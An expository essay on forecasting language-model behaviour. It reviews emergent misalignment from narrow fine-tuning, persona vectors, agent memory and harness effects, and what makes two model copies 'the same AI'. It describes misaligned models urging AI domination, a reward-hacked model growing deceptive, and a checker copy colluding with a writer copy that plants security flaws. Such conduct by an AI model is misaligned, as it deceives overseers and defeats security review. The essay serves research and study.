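The theorem holds for any weights, even those of an untrained network that learns nothing from its prompt, so it can't show that a model is learning from its prompt. The chip also never computes ΔW. Dherin and colleagues did find that the implied weight changes resembled those from real training on the same examples, but only in their small models. The theorem does show that "these weights with this context" and "slightly different weights without it" can describe the same computation.

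### Moving a prompt into the weights

Developers can also make a prompt's effect permanent. In context distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, is given a prompt, and another copy, the student, is not. Training adjusts the student's weights until it responds as if it had been given the prompt. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), researchers have used the method since 2021 to build in fixed text, such as a constitution or persona description, and later a teacher's reasoning.

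*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write a response y to an input x without the prompt c. It then reduces the following quantity, summed over the tokens of the response:

KL( student(next token | x, y so far) ‖ teacher(next token | c, x, y so far) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. Suppose the teacher is our coding agent with the disk-space note, which deletes old files in 30% of runs, and the student is the same agent without the note, which deletes them in 2%. If we treat the whole run as a single choice, the divergence is

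0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.30) + 0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.70) ≈ 0.40 bits

Training would reduce this to zero by raising the student's rate to 30%. The student would then behave like an agent with the note, even though its memory file was empty.

The distinction between weights and context matters little for predicting a model's next action, because someone who knows the resulting policy doesn't need to know whether a prompt or a training run produced it. But where information is stored determines how to find it and how long it will last. A forecaster can read a note in a file, and a programmer can remove its effect by deleting it. Once the note has been distilled into the weights, reading the file no longer helps the forecaster, and the change affects every run of every copy of the new weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) presents a much faster way to make this kind of change than ordinary distillation, so a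 developer could alter weights almost as readily as notes.

Matching the teacher on the training inputs also doesn't guarantee a match on other inputs. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned". They removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666. The trained model then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. GPT-4o trained on sequences produced without the evil instruction gave almost no such answers.

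### Narrow training with broad effects

The numbers experiment followed a discovery that Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested taking expired medicine when asked about boredom, and it answered another question by saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. On a broader set of 48 questions, GPT-4o's rate was only 6%.

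Someone who knew only the model's training tasks would have expected it to write insecure code and otherwise behave normally. They also couldn't have predicted how it would differ from a control model, which Betley and colleagues trained on the same insecure code but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The control model didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples mattered, not just the code.

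The fine-tuned models' behaviour also depended on context. When the researchers asked them to answer in the form of Python code, which resembled their training data, misaligned answers became more common, and some models that had seemed unaffected began to give them. A forecast based on ordinary conversation would have underestimated how often these models would give misaligned answers in a coding tool.

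### The persona selection model

A persona, meaning a stable pattern of character and conduct, is a third candidate for the unit to predict, after the weights and the weights with their context. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hypothesise that a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters during pre-training, when it learns to continue text from books, websites and other sources in which they appear. They propose that post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

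Under this hypothesis, training a model to give a particular answer to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless in other ways too, while someone who writes them for a security class is just being helpful. The hypothesis therefore fits both the original result and the control.

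It also covers cases in which no training task shows the behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is, and they discuss several rivals:

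- **Shoggoth.** The underlying network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The name comes from an alien creature in horror fiction.
- **Operating system.** The network has no goals and simply runs the simulation, so any goals belong to the characters.
- **Router.** Post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between personas, and the switching can serve a goal that none of the personas has.
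- **Actor.** Another humanlike persona plays the Assistant and may distort the part.
- **Narrative.** The network continues a story in which the Assistant is a character, and the story may take a bad turn that the Assistant never intended.

These accounts can lead to different forecasts. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can play either Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If Alice has learned to lie, a forecaster should worry about lies on other subjects. If the model switches to Bob, no persona is lying, but the model might also seem ignorant of other recent events in the same answer.

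One of their tests shows that the Assistant's traits can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a probability problem (heads) and a plan to poison a water supply (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave each outcome about half the probability. This is evidence against the idea that post-training changes only the Assistant's lines. It doesn't settle which of the shoggoth, operating-system and narrative accounts is right, because each can explain the result.

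### Measuring a persona inside the model

For a persona to help with forecasting, an observer needs some way to measure it before the behaviour appears. Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors provides one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure has the model answer questions in ways that show the trait and in ways that suppress it. It records the activations during both sets of answers, and the persona vector is the difference between the averages:

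v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied this to altruism in a small Qwen model. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

The vector v is a direction in the space of possible activations. If a new set of activations, h, extends further in that direction, this indicates that the trait is more strongly present. An experimenter can also replace h with h + αv while the model runs, using a positive α to strengthen the trait or a negative α to weaken it. *PERSONA* (2026) does this for ten personality traits.

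Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found such vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and making things up. System prompts, examples in the context and training data could all shift the model along the same vectors. This makes a persona an attractive unit of prediction, because one measurement can detect a change that came through either the weights or the context. The vectors also seem to form early in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from that stage could still steer the finished model.

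Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona in models' activations. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each. The team averaged the activations for each role and for the models' normal behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the normal average minus the average of all the fully played roles. Consultants and reviewers lie near the Assistant end of the axis, and ghosts and bards lie near the opposite end.

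The team then tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers. They gave Qwen 3 32B and the two other models 2,750 opening turns, each combining a role with a harmless question, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, asked one at a time. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer on the next turn. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Much of the rest depends on which role the model is playing. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models gave harmful answers more often when playing the demon.

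Lu and colleagues also showed that the axis affects behaviour. They set a minimum, τ, for how far the activations must point toward the Assistant:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. If h·v is 2 and τ is 5, the rule adds 3v, which raises h·v to 5. If h·v is already above 5, nothing changes. With the best settings, the rule reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around the model's safeguards, without lowering the model's scores on four tests of ability.

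In longer conversations, coding and writing requests kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer. The persona in this experiment therefore depended heavily on context, and a forecaster trying to identify the current persona should start with the latest message.

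### Persona against a list of training tasks

Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a persona predicts more than a list of training tasks does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most important one the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity perfectly separated the aligned models they examined from the misaligned ones.

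The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data and found no misaligned answers in their tests until between 25% and 75% of the data was incorrect, but the feature had already become more active at 5%. In another experiment, a model whose training rewarded cheating on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, even though the feature was more active and the model had become more deceptive.

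Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model learned about in pre-training.

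Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B process identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions associated with recklessness. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

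Nadaf also found that the direction of the first training step predicted how much the model's preference for misaligned answers would later shift on each question, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But most of this reflected how easily the preference on each question shifted under any training, including training on the educational version of the code. In freely written answers, the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. The persona account predicts the opposite. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so Nadaf didn't isolate the broad effect. All his results come from one model.

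Other results show that knowing the training data still helps predict a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and that no single feature matched any of these kinds. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and tested each model on 350 questions. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

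| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Trials in which it chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

A forecaster who assumed that all six models had acquired the same malicious persona would have predicted the harmful answers reasonably well but been completely wrong about how three of the models described themselves. To predict both correctly, the forecaster would need to know the dataset or describe the persona in more detail.

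In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations before fine-tuning, as it read each test question, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning on harmful data. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Different harmful datasets led to different patterns of answers, so the original model alone did not determine the pattern.

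*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that harmful training damages a model's ability to tell personas apart. Persona would then predict the model's behaviour less well. When the fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they gave more extreme ratings, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more from run to run. In one large model, the activations for different personas had also become less varied. If this is right, some of what looks like a malicious character may come from the model losing its ability to keep any character consistent.

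None of these experiments compares predictions based on a model's persona with predictions based on a list of its training tasks on the same set of answers. The evidence suggests that the persona is more useful for predicting that harmful behaviour will spread to unrelated subjects, and the training data for predicting what form it will take.

### What a persona leaves out

A persona alone can't predict a model's behaviour. Our coding agent deletes old files far more often when it has the disk-space note, though it may be equally helpful and careful either way. The note gives the agent information about the project and need not change its character. Lu and colleagues' measurements support this. In ordinary chats, the main directions that distinguish personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflected the content and grammar of the answers.

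*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts a language model's behaviour from the full context instead. A small neural network takes a condensed record of the language model's activations across the prompt and predicts the model's average activations during the answer. A classifier then uses these predicted activations to estimate whether the answer will show a behaviour such as deception or encouraging self-harm. On new prompts, this method predicted all four tested groups of behaviour better than classifying the prompt's activations directly, though some improvements were small.

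## Memory, scaffolds, tools and sub-agents

Much of what a language-model agent reads before it acts comes from outside the model, such as saved notes, test reports and the output of other agents. This raises the question of whether to count these sources as part of the agent. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people since Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked in *The extended mind* where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins.

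### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They think that saying instead that Otto believes the address is in his notebook, and that the notebook contains "53rd Street", adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does.

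Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin in, but he once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. An observer who ignored the notebooks couldn't predict which man would go where.

Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person uses as part of the mind. They list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
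- He can get the information from it without difficulty.
- He trusts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They consider the fourth feature debatable. The Internet usually fails these criteria, but another person can meet them, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a close connection to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinker. A pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because it is coupled to a mathematician, and nerve cells make muscles contract without being part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that such a process must involve content that, unlike written words, doesn't get its meaning from social convention. Clark answered them in *Coupling,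 Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), and Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind.

A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute. Anyone who has read the notebook will predict that Otto will go to 53rd Street, whether they count it as part of him or part of his surroundings. But Adams and Aizawa are right that parts with similar jobs may work differently. A notebook entry stays the same until someone changes it, while a memory can fade, so a forecast for next year should treat Otto and Inga differently.

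### Checks for a file, a tool and a sub-agent

We can turn the four features into checks on the coding agent from the running example:

| Check | Memory file | Test runner | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent consult it before a relevant action? | In every run, because the scaffold loads it | When the model calls it | When the main agent delegates a search |
| How easily can the agent get the information? | It is already in the context | With one tool call | With one call, which returns only a summary |
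| Does the agent act on it without checking? | Plant a false note and see | Fake a passing test and see | Return a false summary and see |
| Did the agent accept the information earlier? | Yes for its own notes, no for a programmer's edits | No, each report is new | No, each summary is new |

The fourth check doesn't matter for predicting the next action, because a loaded note has the same effect whoever wrote it.

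Zhang and colleagues ran something like the third check with software documentation. On tasks that used the Torch library, agents passed 75.6% of the time with documents for the right version, 71.1% with no documents and 37.8% with documents for the wrong version. The agents evidently trusted the wrong documents, since they did much worse with them than with none. But agents don't automatically trust everything in their context. Another test included a rule marked in the instructions as having the highest priority, and no agent followed it in any run.

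Something can pass the first three checks and still not belong inside the boundary. Once the test runner's report is in the context, knowing how the runner works doesn't help predict the next action. A forecaster who has the code can also run the tests to find out what the report will be. It is simplest to treat the runner as part of the environment and its report as an input, like the calculator in the Cartesian frame.

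The memory file's contents belong inside the agent's boundary for any forecast made before the scaffold loads them. Whether the sub-agent belongs inside depends on when the forecast is made. A forecaster who has seen the sub-agent's summary can ignore the sub-agent when predicting the main agent's next action. At the start of the run there is no summary yet, so the forecaster needs to know the sub-agent's instructions and the files it will search.

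### How a stored note reaches the context

If an agent's weights are frozen, a past session can affect its behaviour only through what the session left behind, such as a note or an altered file. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes three stages in handling notes. In formation, the system picks out information worth keeping from tool outputs, plans and feedback. In evolution, it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. In retrieval, it selects what the model will read. A lesson from an earlier session can be lost at any of these stages.

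Zhang and colleagues describe several routes for the last stage, which fall into three groups:

- **Loaded at the start.** The scaffold puts rule files into the context in full before the first model call, along with any files they import. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder.
- **Retrieved by search.** A program compares the current task with stored fragments of text and adds the most similar ones to the context.
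- **Read on request.** The context contains only a file's name or a short description, and the model calls a tool to fetch the full text.

When an agent loads its notes at the start, past sessions can affect every action. When it searches them instead, a past session matters only if its notes are similar enough to the current query. Some systems search only once, when the task begins, so a note that would be useful later may never appear. When the model chooses which files to open, a file's contents can't affect that choice, because the context contains only the file's name or description until then. A forecaster therefore needs the description to predict the model's next action, and the contents to predict what it does after opening the file.

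Memory searches often miss relevant records. Zhang and colleagues tested three memory systems on 48 coding tasks, each linked to one of 19 records of earlier work. The best system retrieved only 79% of the records on the first request for every related task, and the other two retrieved 63% and 58%. Between 8% and 27% of the tasks needed at least one more request, and for some tasks the systems never retrieved the relevant record.

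Knowing that a note exists also helps a forecaster less if the agent may fail to find it. Suppose the coding agent's scaffold used a search that found the disk-space note half the time. A project with the note would have a deletion rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%, compared with 2% for a project without it. Knowing whether the file contained the note would then give the forecaster only 0.05 bits per run, down from 0.12. Also knowing whether the search had found the note would raise this to 0.11 bits.

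### One model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tests models in two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, the adapter preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

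In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes these results from ARC Prize, along with those for a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol:

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
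| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 54.9% | 98.2% |

*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a formula for dividing such scores between model and harness:

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores. αₘ is how far a model's average lies from μ, and βₕ is the same for a harness. γₘₕ is the extra effect of a particular pairing, and ε is variation between repeated runs. For the four scores above, μ is 80.85, α is ±4.3, β is ±18.25 and γ is ±3.4. If we square these effects, the harness accounts for 92% of the variation, the model for 5% and the pairing for 3%. We can't separate out ε because there is only one score for each pairing. The two models are closely related, and a more varied set would increase the model's share.

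Earlier models show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old context. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's scores across six levels of reasoning effort ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. A forecaster who saw only the standard results would greatly overestimate how much the effort setting matters with the adapter.

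Coding agents can give a very different result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

These percentages look small partly because individual outcomes vary so much. If one scaffold solved 45% of tasks and another 55%, the choice between them would explain only 0.05² / 0.25 = 1% of the variance, although a ten-point gap would matter to most users. We can make a fairer comparison with ARC-AGI-3 by leaving out the variation due to tasks and pairings. The scaffold then accounts for about 10% of the remaining variation on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and 95% on ARC-AGI-3.

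A likely reason is that the coding scaffolds differed mainly in their tools and time limits, while the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differed in what the model kept from one move to the next. The coding scaffolds did affect cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so predicting the bill would require knowing which scaffold the model was using.

Scores differ much more between some coding scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, an agent leaderboard, for a small version of the SWE-bench Verified coding test. Moving from a coding scaffold to a general-purpose one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds.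 But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one.

The survey also covers comparisons of different models in the same scaffold. In one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. In another, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised it from 52.8% to 76.8%. These gains are about as large as the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

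It seems easier to predict which model will do better than to predict how high each will score. In the HAL results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-5 in both scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the models' ranking stable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), pairings of model and scaffold accounted for only about 1% of the variance.

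*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about rankings, based on a test with simulated retail customers. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, and one scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models. But each score came from a single attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks.

### Effects on conduct

Most of these experiments measure whether an agent can finish a task, but a forecaster may care more about whether it follows rules or does damage along the way.

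Zhang and colleagues tested nine rules, including the one about JavaScript headers, with four runs for each. In the Codex scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash each obeyed in 32 of 36 runs, so changing the model didn't change the total. Claude Code also obeyed in 32 runs when the rules were in CLAUDE.md, but in only 14 when they were in AGENTS.md, which its harness didn't load. The rules were mostly easy to follow once a model had read them, so harder ones might have shown a difference between the models.

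In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the instructions, tool descriptions and reference material in its context. The agents handled customer support, healthcare claims or legal drafting in 300 adversarial conversations of 25 turns each. With a vague context, they averaged 4.11 critical failures per conversation. A well-organised context with clear roles and tools reduced this to 1.33. When stricter safety rules and confirmation steps were added, the average was slightly higher, at 1.56.

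Bousetouane also scored each context on seven criteria and compared the scores with the agents' behaviour. The strongest correlation, 0.63, was between how well a context supplied evidence and how well the agent avoided making things up. But all seven criteria improved together between the vague and the well-organised contexts, so we can't tell from the correlations which improvement mattered. Language models graded the contexts and the agents' behaviour, and Bousetouane works for the company behind the evaluation tool.

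### Testing whether a group acts as one unit

A company that runs several agents on one job may want to know whether to predict their behaviour together or separately. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether groups of agents have a structure that the members don't have individually.

Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target. Ten identical guesses also add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can't reach a target of 253 unless its members guess differently.

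Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The analysis uses partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

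I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Either source alone provides the redundant part, but the synergistic part requires both, as in the XOR rule. Mutual information gives only three equations for the four unknowns, so researchers must choose a definition of one part, usually redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that no definition is best for every purpose, though Riedl's results held under two of these definitions.

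One of the tests looks for synergy in how each pair's current guesses predict the same pair's next guesses. Another compares the whole group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error (the total minus the target), and Xₖ is member k's guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. S is positive if the current error predicts the next error better than the members' separate predictions added together.

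Suppose two members each pick 0 or 1 at random, and V records whether they differ. If V stays the same in the next round, it predicts itself perfectly, which is worth 1 bit, while neither member's choice alone helps predict V, so S = 1. Now suppose the members are exact copies that never change, and V is the value they share. V still predicts itself perfectly, but each member also predicts V perfectly, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl and Rosas note more generally that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts provide only redundant information. The formula can also miss synergy in a group with a lot of redundancy.

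Both tests showed synergy on average in all three conditions. In the second test, only about 3.5% of individual groups reached significance at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, but the combined result for all the groups was highly significant. The test can therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but it is a poor way to decide whether one group is a unit.

The game might also produce a positive score even if the agents aren't coordinating. The direction of the group's error determines the feedback that every agent receives, so the error should help predict the next round. Riedl reports that the results also hold against baselines without coordination.

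A third test measured how well the guesses of three members together predicted the group's next error. They predicted almost nothing in the first two conditions, but had some predictive value when the agents had been told to think about each other. In that condition, the best pair predicted the error about as well as all three, so the group's predictability came more from members aligning with the same signal than from three-way patterns. Agents with personas also settled into more distinct roles, especially when they were told to think about each other.

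Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed synergy, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting. These results come from one game, in which the agents never exchanged messages.

### One forecast or several

A joint forecast for a group is better than separate forecasts when the members' actions depend on each other in ways that the separate forecasts leave out. Suppose two sub-agents divide ten files between them, and every split from 0–10 to 10–0 is equally likely. Predicting each sub-agent's share separately leaves log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits of uncertainty twice, or 6.9 bits in all. A joint forecast leaves only 3.46 bits, because one share determines the other. If the forecaster needs only the total number of files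 the pair will check, there is no uncertainty, because the total is always ten.

A forecaster who sees one agent's output before predicting the next may gain nothing from modelling the two as a unit. Suppose a sub-agent lists an old folder as unused in 20% of runs, and the main agent deletes the folder in 90% of those runs and never otherwise. Separate forecasts at the start leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the listing and 0.68 about the deletion, or 1.40 in total. A joint forecast leaves 0.82 bits. Forecasting the listing first, then reading the sub-agent's summary before forecasting the deletion, also leaves an average total of 0.82 bits, without having to model the two agents as a unit.

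If the members act independently once we know their states and inputs, a joint forecast is no more accurate than separate forecasts and needs far more data. For ten agents that each delete or keep a file, a joint forecast has to cover 1,024 possible combinations of actions, while separate forecasts require only ten deletion rates.

A group forecast can also fail when the group changes. Riedl and Rosas note that synergy is fragile because it can depend on every member, while redundancy survives the loss of a member. If one of the two sub-agents crashes before it starts, the other may check any number of files from zero to ten, so the forecast of ten files will usually be wrong.

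## When two actions come from the same AI

Suppose a company has one copy of a language model write programs and another copy check them for security flaws. If the writer slips in a flaw on purpose, the company needs to predict whether the checker will deliberately overlook it. People often ask this as whether the two copies are "the same AI". That question has several correct answers, because the copies have the same weights but may have different instructions, read different files and have learned different jobs in training.

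### Seven senses of sameness

AI safety researchers distinguish at least seven things that two actions can share, and each supports a different kind of forecast.

| What the actions share | When they share it | What one action tells us about the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | Both models come from one pre-training run, whatever fine-tuning followed | Likely gaps in knowledge and broad habits, unless fine-tuning changed them |
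| Exact parameters | The weights are identical | What the other instance would probably do in the same context |
| Context | Both models read the same text | Which facts, instructions or planted falsehoods have reached the other |
| Activations | The same weights process the same opening text | Whether a plan that nobody wrote down could influence both |
| Memory | Both instances can read one memory store | Which notes may affect the other, if it retrieves them |
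| Reward | Training scored the actions together | Whether the two are likely to help each other |
| Role in training | Training gave both the same kind of incentive | How the other will behave when it has that role |

Two actions can share context without sharing activations. In a standard language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the company adds "now check this for flaws" to the end of the writer's transcript, the same model has the same activations for the transcript as before, apart from rounding. Any signal in them that favours sabotage can then affect both the writing and the checking. If the company puts the checking instructions at the start instead, all the later activations change, although most of the text is the same. A different model reading the transcript shares the context but none of the activations.

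In a training method called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a third copy judges them. Someone who sees one debater exaggerate should expect the same from the other debater, but has less reason to expect it from the judge, whose training rewarded something else. The judge can behave differently from the debaters only if the model can tell from its context which role it has.

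### Three players in one transformer

Suppose one transformer plays a board game as red, blue and green in a single transcript. Training adjusts each player's moves using only that player's reward. Red and green are the same AI if we define an AI by its weights, context or activations, but different AIs if we define it by its reward.

If red misunderstands a rule, green probably does too, because they share the same weights. Green's moves can also use whatever the model computed during red's turn, including a plan that red never stated. But we shouldn't expect red to sacrifice a piece so that green can win, because training never rewarded red for green's success. However, green's later moves use activations from red's turns, so green's reward also shapes the computation on those turns unless the developer blocks this effect.

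A developer could have Claude and a GPT model take turns writing one answer, and train them as a single player. The two would share context and reward but no weights or activations. A forecaster would have good reason to expect them to help each other, but less reason to expect them to misread a question in the same way.

With people, these senses almost always coincide, because each person has one body, one set of memories and one set of motives. Some researchers therefore compare AI systems to plants. Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system, and the others stay standing if someone cuts one down. A cutting planted elsewhere would keep Pando's genes but grow its own roots, and a branch from a genetically different aspen could be grafted onto one of Pando's trunks and share its roots.

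We can predict what would happen to the cutting and the graft without deciding whether either is Pando. An inherited weakness would threaten the cutting, and poison in the roots would threaten the graft, but we could infer little about either from lightning striking one trunk. An AI's weights are like genes, a shared memory store is like the roots, and a single context is like whatever happens to one trunk.

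### What a chatbot's user is talking to

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers behind Otto's notebook, has asked which of these things a chatbot's user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the four main candidates he considers:

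- **The model.** This is an abstract function. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations.
- **The physical instance.** This is the hardware that runs the model. But one conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.
- **The virtual instance.** This is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But a service may switch to a different model halfway through.
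- **The thread.** This is a chain of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers prefers this candidate because it survives a switch of models.

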